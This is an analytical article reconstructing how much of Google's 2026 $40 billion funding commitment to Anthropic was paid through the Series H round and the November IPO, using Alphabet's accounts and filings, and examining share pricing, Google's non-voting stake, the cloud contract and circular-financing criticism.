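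Amazon began investing its conditional money sooner. EconoTimes, citing Amazon's accounts, reports that Amazon bought $5 billion of Series G stock and another $5 billion of Series H stock in the second quarter. Amazon said the Series H purchase left $15 billion of the conditional $20 billion available. It had therefore invested a quarter of that money within about ten weeks of the announcement, though it is unclear whether Anthropic had reached a capacity milestone or Amazon wanted to join the new round.

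Both deals limit how much of Anthropic the investor can own. If a payment would take Google above 14.99% or Amazon above 12%, the excess stays as an interest-free note instead of becoming shares, unless the investor waives its own limit. This probably explains why Alphabet wrote "notes receivable or equity".

Amazon still holds $6.2 billion of older notes that did not convert into shares because the conversion would have taken it above its 12% limit. When the notes fall due, Anthropic can repay them in cash, or Amazon can choose to recover the money by deducting it from what it owes Anthropic under their commercial contracts.

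Google may face the same problem. Its earlier stake of about 14%, plus the roughly 2.5% it bought with the first $10 billion, would exceed 14.99%, so either the 14% figure was out of date or the contract counts ownership differently. Either way, Google appears close enough to its limit that some of the conditional $30 billion could become interest-free loans.

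## How much Google had paid by December 2026

By early December 2026, Google had probably paid $30 billion of the $40 billion, in three payments of about $10 billion each. It paid the firm commitment between April and June. In the same months it paid the first $10 billion of the conditional funding, almost certainly by joining Anthropic's Series H funding round. The third payment came with Anthropic's initial public offering (IPO) in November, when Google bought about $10 billion of shares, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Amazon and Google will own 28% of Anthropic after its IPO*.

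No single document lists these payments. Alphabet publishes only a balance for the end of each quarter, and Anthropic announced its May funding round without giving Google's share of it. Some amounts in the table below are therefore calculated by subtraction and marked as estimates. The table counts only money due under the 2026 agreement, not the roughly $3 billion Google had invested earlier.

| Date in 2026 | Paid so far | Firm but unpaid | Conditional and unpaid | Source |
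| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 31 March | nothing | $10.0 billion | $30.0 billion | Alphabet, first-quarter report |
| 30 June | $20 billion (estimate) | nothing (estimate) | $20.0 billion | Alphabet, second-quarter report |
| 30 September | about $20 billion (estimate) | nothing (estimate) | about $20 billion (estimate) | Lichtenberg, total invested before the IPO |
| 19 November, after the listing | about $30 billion (estimate) | nothing (estimate) | about $10 billion (estimate) | Lichtenberg for the purchase, EconoTimes for its effect on the facility |

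### Two payments between April and June

Alphabet reports a notional amount for each type of derivative it holds, which is the sum the contracts refer to. For the Anthropic contract, this is the conditional funding that Google has not yet paid, not an estimate of the contract's value. The notional amount was $30.0 billion on 31 March and $20.0 billion on 30 June.

董's *史上最赚钱的投资之一！谷歌对Anthropic持股价值已飙升至1240亿美元*, a Chinese article based on a Bloomberg report of 24 July, concluded from this that Google had invested about another $10 billion in the second quarter. Alphabet declined to add to its quarterly report.

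The conclusion about the conditional funding is right, but that $10 billion was probably not all Google paid Anthropic that quarter. The separate, firm commitment of $10 billion was also gone from Alphabet's list by 30 June. On that date, Alphabet put its future funding commitments to all companies of this type at $21.9 billion, of which $20.0 billion was the conditional funding. The remaining $1.9 billion was too little to include an unpaid $10 billion. Either Google had paid it or Anthropic had released Google from the commitment, and nothing suggests a release.

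The cash figures suggest that Google made two payments, totaling $20 billion. Alphabet spent $22.1 billion on private companies' securities in the first half of the year, $21.1 billion of it in the second quarter. If $20 billion of the second-quarter spending went to Anthropic, Alphabet spent $1.1 billion on other private companies, close to the $1.0 billion and $1.4 billion it spent on such securities in the first two quarters of 2025. If only $10 billion went to Anthropic, Alphabet spent about $11 billion on other private companies in three months, roughly ten times its usual rate.

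Another check uses the original cost of Alphabet's private holdings. Alphabet values most of them at what it paid until similar shares sell at a different price, but its notes list the original cost separately. That cost rose from $29.5 billion on 31 March to $47.6 billion on 30 June, an increase of $18.2 billion before rounding. Two payments of $10 billion should have raised it by at least $20 billion, about $1.8 billion more than the actual increase.

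SpaceX probably explains part of the gap. Its shares became publicly traded during the quarter, so Alphabet moved them, along with their original cost, out of its private holdings. Alphabet gives their market value on 30 June, $94.1 billion, which doesn't show what it paid for them.

The accounts allow a rough estimate of what Alphabet paid for its SpaceX stake. About $72.6 billion of past gains left the private category during the quarter, and Alphabet recorded another $21.4 billion of gains on marketable and other shares. These total $94.0 billion, nearly the whole value of the stake, which leaves very little for the original cost. Both figures include some other companies, so the estimate could easily be wrong by a billion dollars or more, but the shares almost certainly cost Alphabet far less than $10 billion.

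Alphabet also received about $0.8 billion from selling or redeeming other private holdings in the quarter, which removed their original cost from the category too. A gap of $1.8 billion is therefore about the size to expect. If Alphabet had made only one payment to Anthropic, the increase would exceed the payment, and Alphabet would need to have bought at least $8 billion of other private shares to explain the increase.

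### Google's part in the Series H round

Anthropic announced its $65 billion Series H round on 28 May 2026, at a post-money valuation of $965 billion. Altimeter Capital, Dragoneer, Greenoaks and Sequoia Capital led the round. The total included $15 billion of "previously committed investments from hyperscalers", the companies that run the largest cloud computing networks. Amazon supplied $5 billion of that. Other hyperscalers must have supplied the remaining $10 billion, but Anthropic did not name them.

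Google is much the best candidate. On the day of the announcement, Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Raises at $965 Billion Valuation, Eclipsing OpenAI* (2026) reported that Google had contributed "several billion dollars" as part of a commitment announced earlier. The amount fits as well:

> $15 billion from hyperscalers − $5 billion from Amazon = $10 billion
>
> $30 billion conditional in March − $20 billion conditional in June = $10 billion

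"Several billion" is an odd way to describe $10 billion, but Bloomberg may have known that Google had taken part without having the exact figure. Google could instead have supplied less than $10 billion, with some of the money coming from Microsoft, which is also a hyperscaler and an investor in Anthropic. That explanation is more complicated, because Google's conditional funding would have had to fall by the rest of the $10 billion in some other way within the same quarter.

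It is less clear whether the $10 billion Google put into the Series H round came from its firm commitment or its conditional funding. "Previously committed" describes the firm commitment at least as well, and Google paid both in the same quarter. Amazon's purchases suggest the money was conditional funding. Amazon's initial $5 billion bought Series G stock at February's price, and only its Series H purchase came out of its conditional funding. If Google did the same with twice as much money, its firm $10 billion bought shares at the $350 billion valuation that Anthropic had announced, and its Series H money came out of the conditional $30 billion.

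It seems very unlikely that Google's firm commitment went into Series H. Google would then have paid more than twice the share price Anthropic had announced for that investment in April, and the fall in the conditional funding would still be unexplained. Either way, Google had paid about $20 billion by the end of June.

Only $50 billion of the $65 billion round announced in May was new commitments. The other $15 billion was money that Amazon and, presumably, Google had promised in April, so adding the two months' announcements together would count it twice.

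### Did Anthropic meet a milestone?

On the most literal reading of Alphabet's accounts, Anthropic met a milestone between April and June, asked for a tranche, and received $10 billion. This is consistent with Anthropic's statement that it has historically exceeded its revenue targets.

Google may instead have joined Series H as an ordinary investor and agreed with Anthropic to deduct its purchase from the $30 billion. In that case, Anthropic would not have had to meet a milestone or request the money, so the payment would be no evidence of how hard the targets are.

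The deduction is the better explanation, mainly because Anthropic reported that it had drawn nothing from Google's facility as of 30 June. That is hard to reconcile with an ordinary $10 billion tranche in the second quarter, but it makes sense if Google bought Series H shares and the facility shrank without Anthropic drawing on it.

The timing also makes a deduction more likely. Amazon and Google both put previously committed money into the same round, although their contracts set different conditions. Anthropic might have met both sets of conditions just before the round, but that would be quite a coincidence. A large round in which both companies wanted shares explains why they paid at the same time.

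Anthropic's prospectus also describes this kind of deduction for Google's purchase at the IPO. This shows that the companies were willing to count a share purchase against the facility, but it doesn't prove that they did so in May, because the provision covers a later event.

Some mixture is possible. Anthropic may have met the conditions for a first tranche, and the companies may then have agreed that Google would use the money to buy Series H shares instead of waiting for a formal request. Anthropic could still have said accurately that it had drawn nothing. Alphabet's second-quarter report doesn't mention deductions, and nobody can rule this version out without the redacted parts of the contract.

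### Between the summer and the IPO

The $20 billion in the table for 30 September is an estimate, not a figure quoted from Alphabet's third-quarter report, which is dated 28 October. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) lists the report's largest promises, including more than $900 billion of purchase commitments and nearly $100 billion of guarantees on behalf of other companies. These are separate from the funding for Anthropic.

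Google had probably paid about $20 billion of the commitment by December 2026. Lichtenberg puts Google's total investment in Anthropic before the IPO at about $23 billion, which matches the roughly $3 billion it had invested before 2026 plus the two payments in the second quarter. That leaves no room for another large payment between July and the middle of November, although the rounding could hide one of a few hundred million dollars.

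This also gives some support to the $20 billion estimate for June, though Lichtenberg may have reached the $23 billion figure by adding up the same company reports. The article's figure for Amazon, about $18 billion, matches the total of Amazon's known investments of $8 billion up to 2025 and $10 billion in 2026.

### The option to buy shares at the IPO

Anthropic disclosed in the prospectus version it filed on 2 November that Google could buy up to $10 billion of Class N stock at the IPO price. Class N is common stock that generally carries no vote, and Anthropic's strategic business partners hold most of it. It carries the same economic interest in the company as the Class A shares that Anthropic sold to the public, and it converts to Class A in certain transfers.

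Google would buy the shares through a private placement, a sale to chosen buyers outside the public offering. EconoTimes reported that any amount Google spent would reduce the remaining conditional funding by the same amount. If Google bought $6 billion of shares, for example, that funding would fall from $20 billion to $14 billion.

The option let Google invest without waiting for Anthropic to request money or meet a target. Anthropic would get cash in November that it might otherwise never have received, but would have less to draw on later. This is a disadvantage because a facility that stays open until 2030 is most useful in a year when other investors are reluctant, provided Anthropic can still meet the conditions. In 2026, Anthropic had no trouble finding other investors.

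Anthropic reported no exercise of the option in its 2 November filing. Eight days later it filed a second amendment and began its roadshow, the meetings at which a company presents itself to investors before an IPO. The amendment named seven companies that had agreed to buy shares in a $26 billion private placement: Google, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an affiliate of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Names Seven Buyers for Conditional $26 Billion Placement* (2026).

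Each buyer committed separately, so none was responsible for another's purchase. All the purchases depended on the IPO going ahead, and the buyers were to pay the IPO price, which Anthropic then expected to be between $70 and $78 a share.

EconoTimes reports that, according to the amendment, Google's purchase "includes funding part of investment obligations it had already committed to". By 10 November, then, Google had agreed to buy shares using at least some of the conditional funding. This is strong evidence that Google had taken up the option, although the reports of the filing do not use the word "exercise".

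Anthropic set the final price at $83 a share, above the expected range, and its shares were due to begin trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November. Lichtenberg, citing the final prospectus, reports that Google took about $10 billion of the placement. That is 38% of the $26 billion and leaves about $16 billion for the other six companies. At $83 a share, $10 billion buys about 120 million shares, compared with about 143 million at the bottom of the expected range.

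Google probably paid a day or so after trading began. Its purchase depended on the IPO closing, which happens when the buyers pay and receive their shares, usually one or two business days after the first trades. The reports do not give the date of Google's payment, but none mentions a problem with the placement.

### What remained after the listing

If all of Google's purchase counted against the facility, $10 billion remained of the original $30 billion:

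> $30 billion − $10 billion (second quarter) − $10 billion (IPO) = $10 billion

This is the most likely figure, but it depends on what it means that the purchase "includes" funding part of Google's existing obligations. The whole purchase may have come out of the facility, using up half of the remaining $20 billion. Or Google may have drawn only some of it from the facility and paid for the rest with new money.

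On the second reading, Google might have taken, say, $6 billion from the facility and added $4 billion of new money. That would leave $14 billion in the facility, and Google would have paid $26 billion of the $40 billion announced in April, plus the $4 billion of new money.

The first reading fits the terms of the option better. Google could buy up to $10 billion of shares under the option, with every dollar reducing the facility, and it bought about $10 billion. The second reading would require Google to have used only part of the option, even though it could have covered the whole purchase, and to have bought the remaining shares at the same price under another arrangement. Google might have done this to keep more of the facility available to Anthropic, but nothing in the reports of the filings suggests it did.

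The balance should be below $20 billion, because at least part of the IPO purchase counted against the facility. It is very unlikely to be much below $10 billion, because the option allowed a deduction of at most $10 billion and Google seems to have made no other large payment after June.

The last $10 billion or so remained conditional, and Anthropic has until December 2030 to request it. Amazon's conditional funding may expire earlier. According to *Anthropic IPO Preview*, Amazon reported in July that its facility would expire 30 months after a "liquidity event". If the November listing counts as one, the facility would expire in May 2029.

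Alphabet's annual report, due in early 2027, should show whether Google's IPO purchase came entirely out of the facility. If it did, and Google and Anthropic made no other change before the end of the year, the notional amount of Alphabet's equity derivatives on 31 December will be about $10 billion. A clearly higher figure would mean that part of the purchase was new money.

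## The price at which the conditional money buys shares

The $350 billion valuation almost certainly applied only to the first $10 billion. Google has probably paid about the market price for the shares it has since bought with the conditional money, and it is unlikely to get the rest of its shares at February's price. Neither company has published the pricing terms, so the evidence comes from Google's purchases and the value Alphabet puts on the contract in its accounts.

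### How the April reports described the price

Quartz wrote that Google would invest up to $40 billion "at a $350 billion valuation". Read literally, this means even money Google pays in 2030 would buy shares at the February 2026 price.

Bloomberg, which Quartz credited, gave that valuation only for the "$10 billion now in cash" and mentioned the other $30 billion in a separate sentence, without a price. It would be odd for Anthropic to leave out a promise to sell shares at February's price for almost five years, which would have been the most striking term in the deal. But Bloomberg was summarising what Anthropic had told it, so the same price could still have applied to both sums.

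### Fixed and market prices

A right to buy shares at a fixed price becomes more valuable as the company does, but a right to buy at the market price doesn't, because the investor always gets a dollar's worth of shares for a dollar.

The table shows what $10 billion would buy under each arrangement. The fixed price is $259.14 a share, which investors paid in February's Series G round. Forge lists a price of $589.01 a share for May's Series H round.

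| Share price when Google pays | Value of the shares at a fixed price of $259.14 | Value of the shares at the market price |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $129.57 (half February's price) | $5.0 billion | $10 billion |
| $259.14 | $10.0 billion | $10 billion |
| $589.01 | $22.7 billion | $10 billion |

The first $10 billion bought about 2.5% of Anthropic at the Series G price. At the Series H valuation of $965 billion, the same sum buys 1.04% (10 ÷ 965).

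At $259.14 a share, the full $30 billion of conditional funding would buy Google about 116 million shares, worth $68 billion at the Series H price of $589.01. At the Series H price, it would buy about 51 million shares. The lower price would dilute Anthropic's other shareholders more, because the company would issue more than twice as many shares for the same cash.

Anthropic's public offering in November included both kinds of deal. *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the seven suppliers, including Google, that bought $26.0 billion of stock at the offering price with Amazon, whose older notes convert into a fixed 1.84 billion shares. Anthropic set the price at $83, above the $74 midpoint of its expected range. Compared with the midpoint, this price reduced the suppliers' purchase from 351 million shares to 313 million and raised the value of Amazon's claim by about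 $16.6 billion, to $152.8 billion.

### What Google's purchases suggest

EconoTimes reports that Google had an option to buy shares at the public offering price, so Google got no discount on the roughly $10 billion of shares it bought in the offering. Most or all of that purchase counted against the conditional funding.

This would have been a terrible trade if Google could have insisted on February's price for the same money. Anthropic probably split its stock between the two dates, so we have to adjust the share prices for the split before comparing them to see how bad the trade would have been.

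The split was probably ten for one. The prospectus gave a total of 15.9 billion shares after the offering, including options and stock promised to employees. Adding the 1.84 billion shares for Amazon's notes makes about 17.7 billion. At $83 each, those shares are worth $1.47 trillion, close to the reported valuation of about $1.5 trillion, so the total seems right. Subtracting the roughly 1.1 billion shares sold in the offering and the placement leaves about 16.6 billion, about ten times the 1.64 billion implied by the Series H price and valuation.

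If that is right, February's price of $259.14 a share is equivalent to about $25.91 after the split. Google's $10 billion bought about 120 million shares at $83, but it would have bought about 386 million at February's price. Google would hardly have used up a right to buy 386 million shares to get only 120 million. Either February's price never applied to the conditional funding, or Google could not make Anthropic sell at that price.

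The Series H purchase supports the same conclusion, though less clearly. Anthropic (2026) included the big cloud companies' money in the total for that round, so they presumably paid the same price as everyone else. However, Forge lists Amazon but not Google among the key investors who paid $589.01, so Google's price is not confirmed.

### How Alphabet values the contract

Alphabet's accounts contain separate evidence about the price, because Alphabet must estimate every quarter what its contract for the conditional funding is worth. It classes the contract as an equity derivative, which is a contract whose value depends on the value of a company's shares.

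Suppose you sign a contract to buy a car next month for $20,000, which is the contract's notional amount. If similar cars then go up to $25,000, the contract is worth $5,000 to you, because it lets you pay $5,000 less than the current price. This is its fair value, and it would be an asset in your accounts. If similar cars instead fall to $18,000, you have to overpay by $2,000, and the contract is a $2,000 liability. But if you had agreed to pay whatever such cars cost next month, the contract would be worth about nothing the whole time.

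Alphabet wrote that the contract's fair value on 31 March was "not material" but gave no figure. Its table of fair values lists a liability of only $39 million on other contracts but has no line for equity derivatives, so the contract's value was probably small even in absolute terms.

On 30 June, with $20.0 billion of the conditional funding left, Alphabet reported the contract as a liability of $457 million and recorded no asset. In the same quarter, it recorded a loss of $457 million on equity derivatives.

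Between those two dates, Anthropic's valuation rose from $380 billion to $965 billion, while the value of Google's contract became slightly negative. That is very hard to explain if the contract let Google buy shares at February's price.

### What a fixed price would have been worth

Suppose that Google could buy the remaining $20 billion of shares at the Series G price. To value that right, we need to know how much the share price had risen, leaving out the growth in valuation that came from new money. Anthropic was worth about $395 billion after the April investments from Amazon and Google, and $900 billion just before it received the $65 billion from Series H:

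> 900 ÷ 395 = 2.28
>
> $20 billion × 2.28 = $45.6 billion
>
> $45.6 billion − $20 billion = $25.6 billion

Forge's two listed share prices give almost the same ratio, 2.27. Google would therefore have held a right worth roughly $25 billion, ignoring the chance that Anthropic would miss its targets. Alphabet instead reported a liability less than a fiftieth of that amount.

A different fixed price doesn't solve the problem. If the price had been set at $589.01, the contract would have been worth close to zero in June. But in March it would have committed Google to paying $30 billion for shares worth about $13 billion, and Alphabet could hardly have called that immaterial. A contract that binds both sides can't be worth almost nothing at two such different share prices unless the purchase price moves with the share price.

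The conditional funding shrank by $10 billion in the second quarter. If Google had used that $10 billion to buy shares under the contract at February's price, when Series H investors were paying $589.01 a share, it would have immediately gained about $12.7 billion. I would expect some of that gain to appear in Alphabet's results from equity derivatives.

But the quarter's loss equals, to the nearest million dollars, the liability on the remaining $20 billion, so it includes no gain or loss on the part that Google had completed. A purchase at the market price would produce this result. The match is supporting evidence and not proof, because Alphabet could have recorded such a gain with the gains on its shareholdings.

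Anthropic's notes to Amazon show how a fixed price normally appears in company accounts. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) attributes Anthropic's paper loss of about $80 billion in the first half of 2026 to the rise in its stock, which forced the company to revalue its convertible notes. When a company has promised shares at an old price, a rising share price makes the promise more expensive for the company and more valuable to the investor. If Google had held such a promise, Alphabet should have reported a large gain.

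### Could the estimate be misleading?

Alphabet's figure is a fairly uncertain estimate. Alphabet puts this contract in Level 3, the accounting category for fair values that depend heavily on a company's own assumptions. Level 1 values come from quoted market prices, and Level 2 values come from prices of similar things.

A rough estimate could easily be wrong by a few hundred million dollars, but an error of $25 billion is much less plausible. Alphabet can't have overlooked the rise in Anthropic's value either. It recorded $77.5 billion of gains on its private shareholdings in the same quarter and wrote that those holdings consisted mainly of its investment in one private company.

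Low odds of meeting the targets don't explain the liability, because they can only bring the value closer to zero, not below it. Alphabet uses "probability-weighted" models, which multiply each possible result by its likelihood. If Anthropic had a 10% chance of meeting the conditions, a right that would be worth $25 billion if they were met would be valued at about $2.5 billion. At a 2% chance, it would be valued at $500 million. The odds were probably good, since Anthropic had historically exceeded its revenue targets.

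The inputs Alphabet lists for these models also fit a market price better than a fixed one. They include credit default rates, interest rates and the risk that the other party fails to perform, but not volatility, a measure of how much a price moves. Volatility matters a great deal when valuing a right to buy shares at a fixed price, and Alphabet does list it for its private shareholdings. However, the list for the derivatives is incomplete, and it also covers Alphabet's guarantees for data centres, where credit risk is the main concern.

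The calculation of $25 billion assumes that Google would get the shares once Anthropic met its targets. The best objection is that Anthropic chooses whether to request the money, and it would have little reason to sell shares at $259.14 when other investors were paying $589.01. The table shows what a fixed price of $259.14 would imply in each case, before allowing for the targets.

| Who decides on the purchase | Value to Google on 31 March | Value to Google on 30 June |
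| --- | --- | --- |
| Google | an asset, since Google could wait for the price to rise | an asset of at least $25 billion |
| Neither, because both have to go through with it | about nothing | an asset of about $25 billion |
| Anthropic | a liability, since Anthropic could sell to Google if the price fell | a smaller liability |
| *What Alphabet reported* | *not material* | *a liability of $457 million* |

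If Anthropic decides whether to use the facility, a fixed price insures it against a fall in its share price. Anthropic would use the facility only if its shares were worth less than $259.14, and Google would then have to overpay. This insurance should have been worth most in March, when the share price was close to the fixed price, and much less by June, but the reported liability rose between those dates. The insurance could have been worth little on both dates, though, because in a slump that made it useful, Anthropic would probably miss the revenue targets attached to the money. Other terms could account for the increase in the liability.

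The accounts are therefore strong evidence against a fixed price that benefits Google, which is what Quartz's description would suggest to most readers. They don't rule out a fixed price that only Anthropic can use.

### Where the $457 million might come from

A contract to buy at exactly the market price should be worth about zero, so the liability still needs an explanation. It equals about 2.3% of the $20 billion, as if Google expected to pay $20 billion for investments worth about $19.5 billion.

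A likely cause of the $457 million liability is the interest-free notes that Google receives for any part of a payment that would take it over its 14.99% ownership limit. These notes are worth less than the cash Google lends. Rijo reports that Anthropic normally pays Broadcom 9% interest on its notes. To a lender that could earn 9% elsewhere, $1 billion repaid without interest after five years is worth about $650 million today. On the same terms, about $1.3 billion of these notes would produce the whole liability.

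This would also explain why the liability appeared in June. Google had bought about $20 billion of shares during the quarter and was probably closer to its ownership limit, so it was more likely to receive notes for later payments. But the five-year term is an assumption, and the calculation ignores any right to convert the notes into shares later, which would make the notes more valuable.

Other terms could have the same effect. The contract might use a formula that sets the price slightly above the market, or Alphabet might have allowed for the risk that Google would have to pay at a bad time. A single net figure isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

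### The hidden conversion prices

Rijo found that Anthropic had blacked out several conversion prices in the financing agreements it filed in October. A conversion price is the price per share at which a note turns into stock. The hidden prices may belong to Google's notes, or to Amazon's or Broadcom's, so the agreements may not show the price at which Google's conditional money buys shares.

The redactions call for some caution about the market-price explanation. A company has little reason to redact a clause that only refers to the current share price, so a redacted conversion term is more likely to set a specific price, a discount or a cap. If Google's notes have a term like that, some of the conditional money could still buy shares on better terms than other investors get.

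A large discount seems inconsistent with Alphabet's accounts, however. At 10% below the market price, $20 billion would buy shares worth $22.2 billion. If Google was certain to buy them, its right to do so would be worth about $2.2 billion, and Alphabet would normally report that as an asset. A discount could exist only if it was small, unlikely to apply, or outweighed by terms that cost Google money.

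### What Google has paid per share

The table shows Google's purchases if it paid the Series G price for its first $10 billion, the Series H price for its second and the offering price for its third. It adjusts all three for the probable ten-for-one split.

| Purchase | Price per share after the split | Shares bought for $10 billion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Firm commitment | $25.91 | 386 million |
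| Series H | $58.90 | 170 million |
| Public offering | $83.00 | 120 million |

Google would have bought about 676 million shares for $30 billion, at an average of about $44 each. More than half of those shares would have come from the first $10 billion, the only part of the deal for which Anthropic announced a price in April. If Google had paid February's price for every share, the same money would have bought about 1.16 billion shares.

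The share price for the last $10 billion or so is still unknown. If it is the market price when Google pays, Google will get $10 billion worth of shares, less any amount that stays as notes. If it is February's price, the money would buy shares worth about $32 billion at the offering price. However, Anthropic would have to request the money first, and would give up about $22 billion of value by doing so.

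## What Google receives: shares, votes and cloud revenue

After Anthropic's public offering, Google held 13.4% of the company in non-voting shares, worth about $147 billion at the offering price. Anthropic has also promised to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033. Critics call this two-way flow of money circular financing.

### The size and value of the stake

Court documents first made the size of Google's stake public in 2025. They showed that Google owned 14% of Anthropic and could own no more than 15%, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Google owns 14 percent of generative AI business Anthropic*.

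Nolan (2026), in *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic*, used the same 14% in June 2026 and valued the stake at roughly $135 billion, 14% of the $965 billion Series H valuation. This estimate is probably too high, because the valuation counts options and convertible notes as if they were already shares, while the 14% seems to cover only existing shares.

Counting Google's shares gives a value lower than $135 billion. Lichtenberg reports that Google held 1.77 billion shares after the IPO. It bought about 120 million of them in the private placement, so it had about 1.65 billion before. Cape Fear Advisors confirm that Anthropic split its stock ten for one in September. Adjusted for the split, the Series H price is $58.90 a share, which makes Google's earlier holding worth about $97 billion. Cape Fear Advisors also put Alphabet's entire portfolio of private companies at about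 31% of its revenue, or roughly $125 billion, which is too small to include a $135 billion stake in Anthropic.

| | Just before the IPO | Just after the IPO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google's shares | about 1.65 billion | 1.77 billion |
| Share of Anthropic's issued stock | about 14% (estimate) | 13.4% |
| Price per share | $58.90 (Series H) | $83.00 (IPO) |
| Value of the stake | about $97 billion | about $147 billion |
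| Total Google had invested | about $23 billion | about $33 billion |

Google's percentage fell slightly even though it bought $10 billion of stock, because Anthropic sold far more to other investors. The 13.4% leaves out 147 million extra shares that the underwriters, the banks running the offering, chose to buy. Anthropic (2026) announced that purchase on 20 November. Including those shares lowers Google's percentage to about 13.3%.

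Most of Google's stake comes from its older investments. If its 2026 purchases brought it about 676 million shares, the other 1.1 billion came from the roughly $3 billion it had invested earlier. At the IPO price, those older shares were worth about $91 billion, while the shares it bought for $30 billion in 2026 were worth $56 billion.

The value of Google's stake has changed a lot since then. On 2 December, 中财网's *Anthropic 1210亿云承诺 谷歌真实获利远超持股* (2026), a short item on a Chinese financial site, put it at about $189 billion after Anthropic's shares rose nearly 16% in a day. That implies about $107 a share.

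### Whether the ownership cap limits the conditional money

The cap probably won't limit how many shares Google gets for the conditional money. If it did, Anthropic would still receive the same amount of cash, because any excess over the cap would become a note. Google's agreement for the IPO purchase had a similar provision, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026).

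The cap doesn't seem to have taken effect so far. Cape Fear Advisors found that Amazon held every Anthropic note outstanding before the IPO, so none of Google's money was in notes then.

Zinner (2026) reports in *Anthropic After the IPO* that $10 billion of the conditional funding remained after the listing, so Google's whole IPO purchase counted toward that funding. The table shows how investing the remaining $10 billion would change Google's stake at different share prices, if Anthropic issued no other new shares.

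| Share price when Google pays | New shares for $10 billion | Google's stake if all of it became shares |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $83 | 120 million | 14.0% |
| $50 | 200 million | 14.5% |
| $37 | 270 million | 15.0% |
| $30 | 333 million | 15.4% |

Anthropic's share price would have to fall by more than half before the 14.99% cap mattered. Even then, Google could waive it.

Google's contract may leave it more room below its ownership limit than this. Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic's issued stock despite a 12% cap that it chose not to waive, so Amazon's contract must measure ownership in some other way. Amazon's 1.94 billion shares are 12% of about 16.2 billion, which is close to Anthropic's total once options and stock promised to employees are included. If Google's contract also includes these in the total, Google owns only about 11% and is well below its limit. It would then have been well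 below the limit in June too, which would make interest-free notes a less likely explanation for the $457 million liability in Alphabet's accounts.

### Shares without votes

Google can't vote its Class N shares except where the law requires it. Shares it sells to an unaffiliated buyer generally convert to Class A shares, which carry one vote each, according to Anthropic's prospectus. According to the 2025 court documents, Google also had no board seat and no right to send an observer to board meetings.

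Google would not control Anthropic even if its shares carried votes. Anthropic's seven co-founders hold a single special share with 50.1% of the general shareholder vote, and that vote elects only three of the seven directors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial interest in Anthropic, elects the other four.

Non-voting shares also reduce what Anthropic has to disclose. Cape Fear Advisors points out that the prospectus defines principal holders and related persons by their voting securities, so Google and Amazon don't appear in the sections where investors would normally look for conflicts of interest.

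### Influence through money and chips

Google might not need votes to influence Anthropic, because it can withhold $10 billion. If Anthropic misses its revenue targets, Google can defer the funding or ask for something in return for overlooking the miss. This argument was stronger in March, when the conditional funding was $30 billion, as much as Anthropic had raised in all of Series G.

The remaining $10 billion now gives Google fairly little leverage over Anthropic. Anthropic expects to keep about $117 billion from the IPO and the private placement, according to Zinner. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports from the amended filing that Anthropic already had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. The remaining $10 billion is about 4% of those two amounts combined. Withholding it would also put Google's own stake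 at risk, since a 7% fall in Anthropic's share price would cost Google about $10 billion.

The targets give Google little influence over how Anthropic behaves because they concern revenue, which Anthropic wants to increase anyway. No published account of the contract mentions conditions on research, products or safety policy.

Google has more influence as a supplier and distributor. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that cloud providers may put their own computing needs, or those of other customers, "including competitors in which they have invested", ahead of Anthropic's, and that they may learn things about Anthropic that help their competing products. Lichtenberg also quotes Anthropic describing the resulting conflicts of interest as "difficult to fully anticipate or mitigate". About 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came through the marketplaces of Google, Amazon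 and Microsoft, so the three companies can see its prices.

Lina Khan opened an inquiry into deals like Google's with Anthropic when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission. She told Axios in November that the stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" that had worried regulators.

Risk factors are a poor guide to how likely a problem is, because companies protect themselves from lawsuits by listing almost anything that could go wrong. Zinner describes the contractual rights that suppliers hold over financing and rent, but adds that the existence of these rights doesn't show that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic. Most of the influence described in the prospectus comes from Anthropic's need for chips and customers, so Google would have that influence even without investing.

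### The cloud contract

Under the cloud deal, Google would supply Anthropic with five gigawatts of capacity over five years. Axios reported the capacity in April but not what Anthropic would pay for it.

The final prospectus, which Lichtenberg cites, confirms the minimum spend of about $121.3 billion and gives its period as April 2026 to July 2033. If Anthropic spends less, it must pay the difference, subject to some adjustments. Sean reports that the companies amended the contract through October, which probably explains why the first public filing gave a lower minimum.

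It is unclear whether the $121.3 billion pays for all five gigawatts. The contract lasts more than seven years, not five, and the published accounts of the filing don't give the amount of capacity that the minimum covers. Anthropic has also committed to spend an estimated $125 billion to $150 billion on further TPU capacity, to be delivered between 2028 and 2031. Google is only one of the suppliers, so outsiders can't tell how much of that money it will get.

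Spread evenly, the minimum comes to about $16.5 billion a year. If Google also won half of the later TPU spending, its revenue from Anthropic would be about $32 billion to $35 billion a year while that capacity was being delivered. Google also earns fees on Claude sales through its marketplace. Google has to build and power the data centres first, so this revenue is not all profit.

### The charge of circular financing

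In *Circular Financing Doesn't End with Nvidia*, the economist Baker (2026) criticizes Google and Amazon, arguing that a substantial part of the money Anthropic spends on their computing power comes from the two companies, either directly through their investments or indirectly because their backing encouraged others to invest. He accepts that there is nothing wrong with investing in a promising startup that is also a customer.

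The full charge has three parts:

1. Google's money returns to it as cloud fees.
2. Those fees make Google's revenue look stronger than it is.
3. Google's investment props up Anthropic's valuation, which then increases the value of Google's own stake.

#### Does the money come back as fees?

Some of Google's investment surely returns to it as cloud revenue, but the investment can pay for only part of the cloud contract. The $30 billion that Google has paid in 2026 is about a quarter of the contract's $121.3 billion minimum. The full $40 billion would be a third, so Anthropic has to find at least two thirds elsewhere.

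The timing is more favourable to the critics. Google paid its $30 billion within eight months of the contract's start, which is enough to cover the first 22 months of minimum payments at $16.5 billion a year. The money would last longer if the payments start low and rise as Google delivers more capacity.

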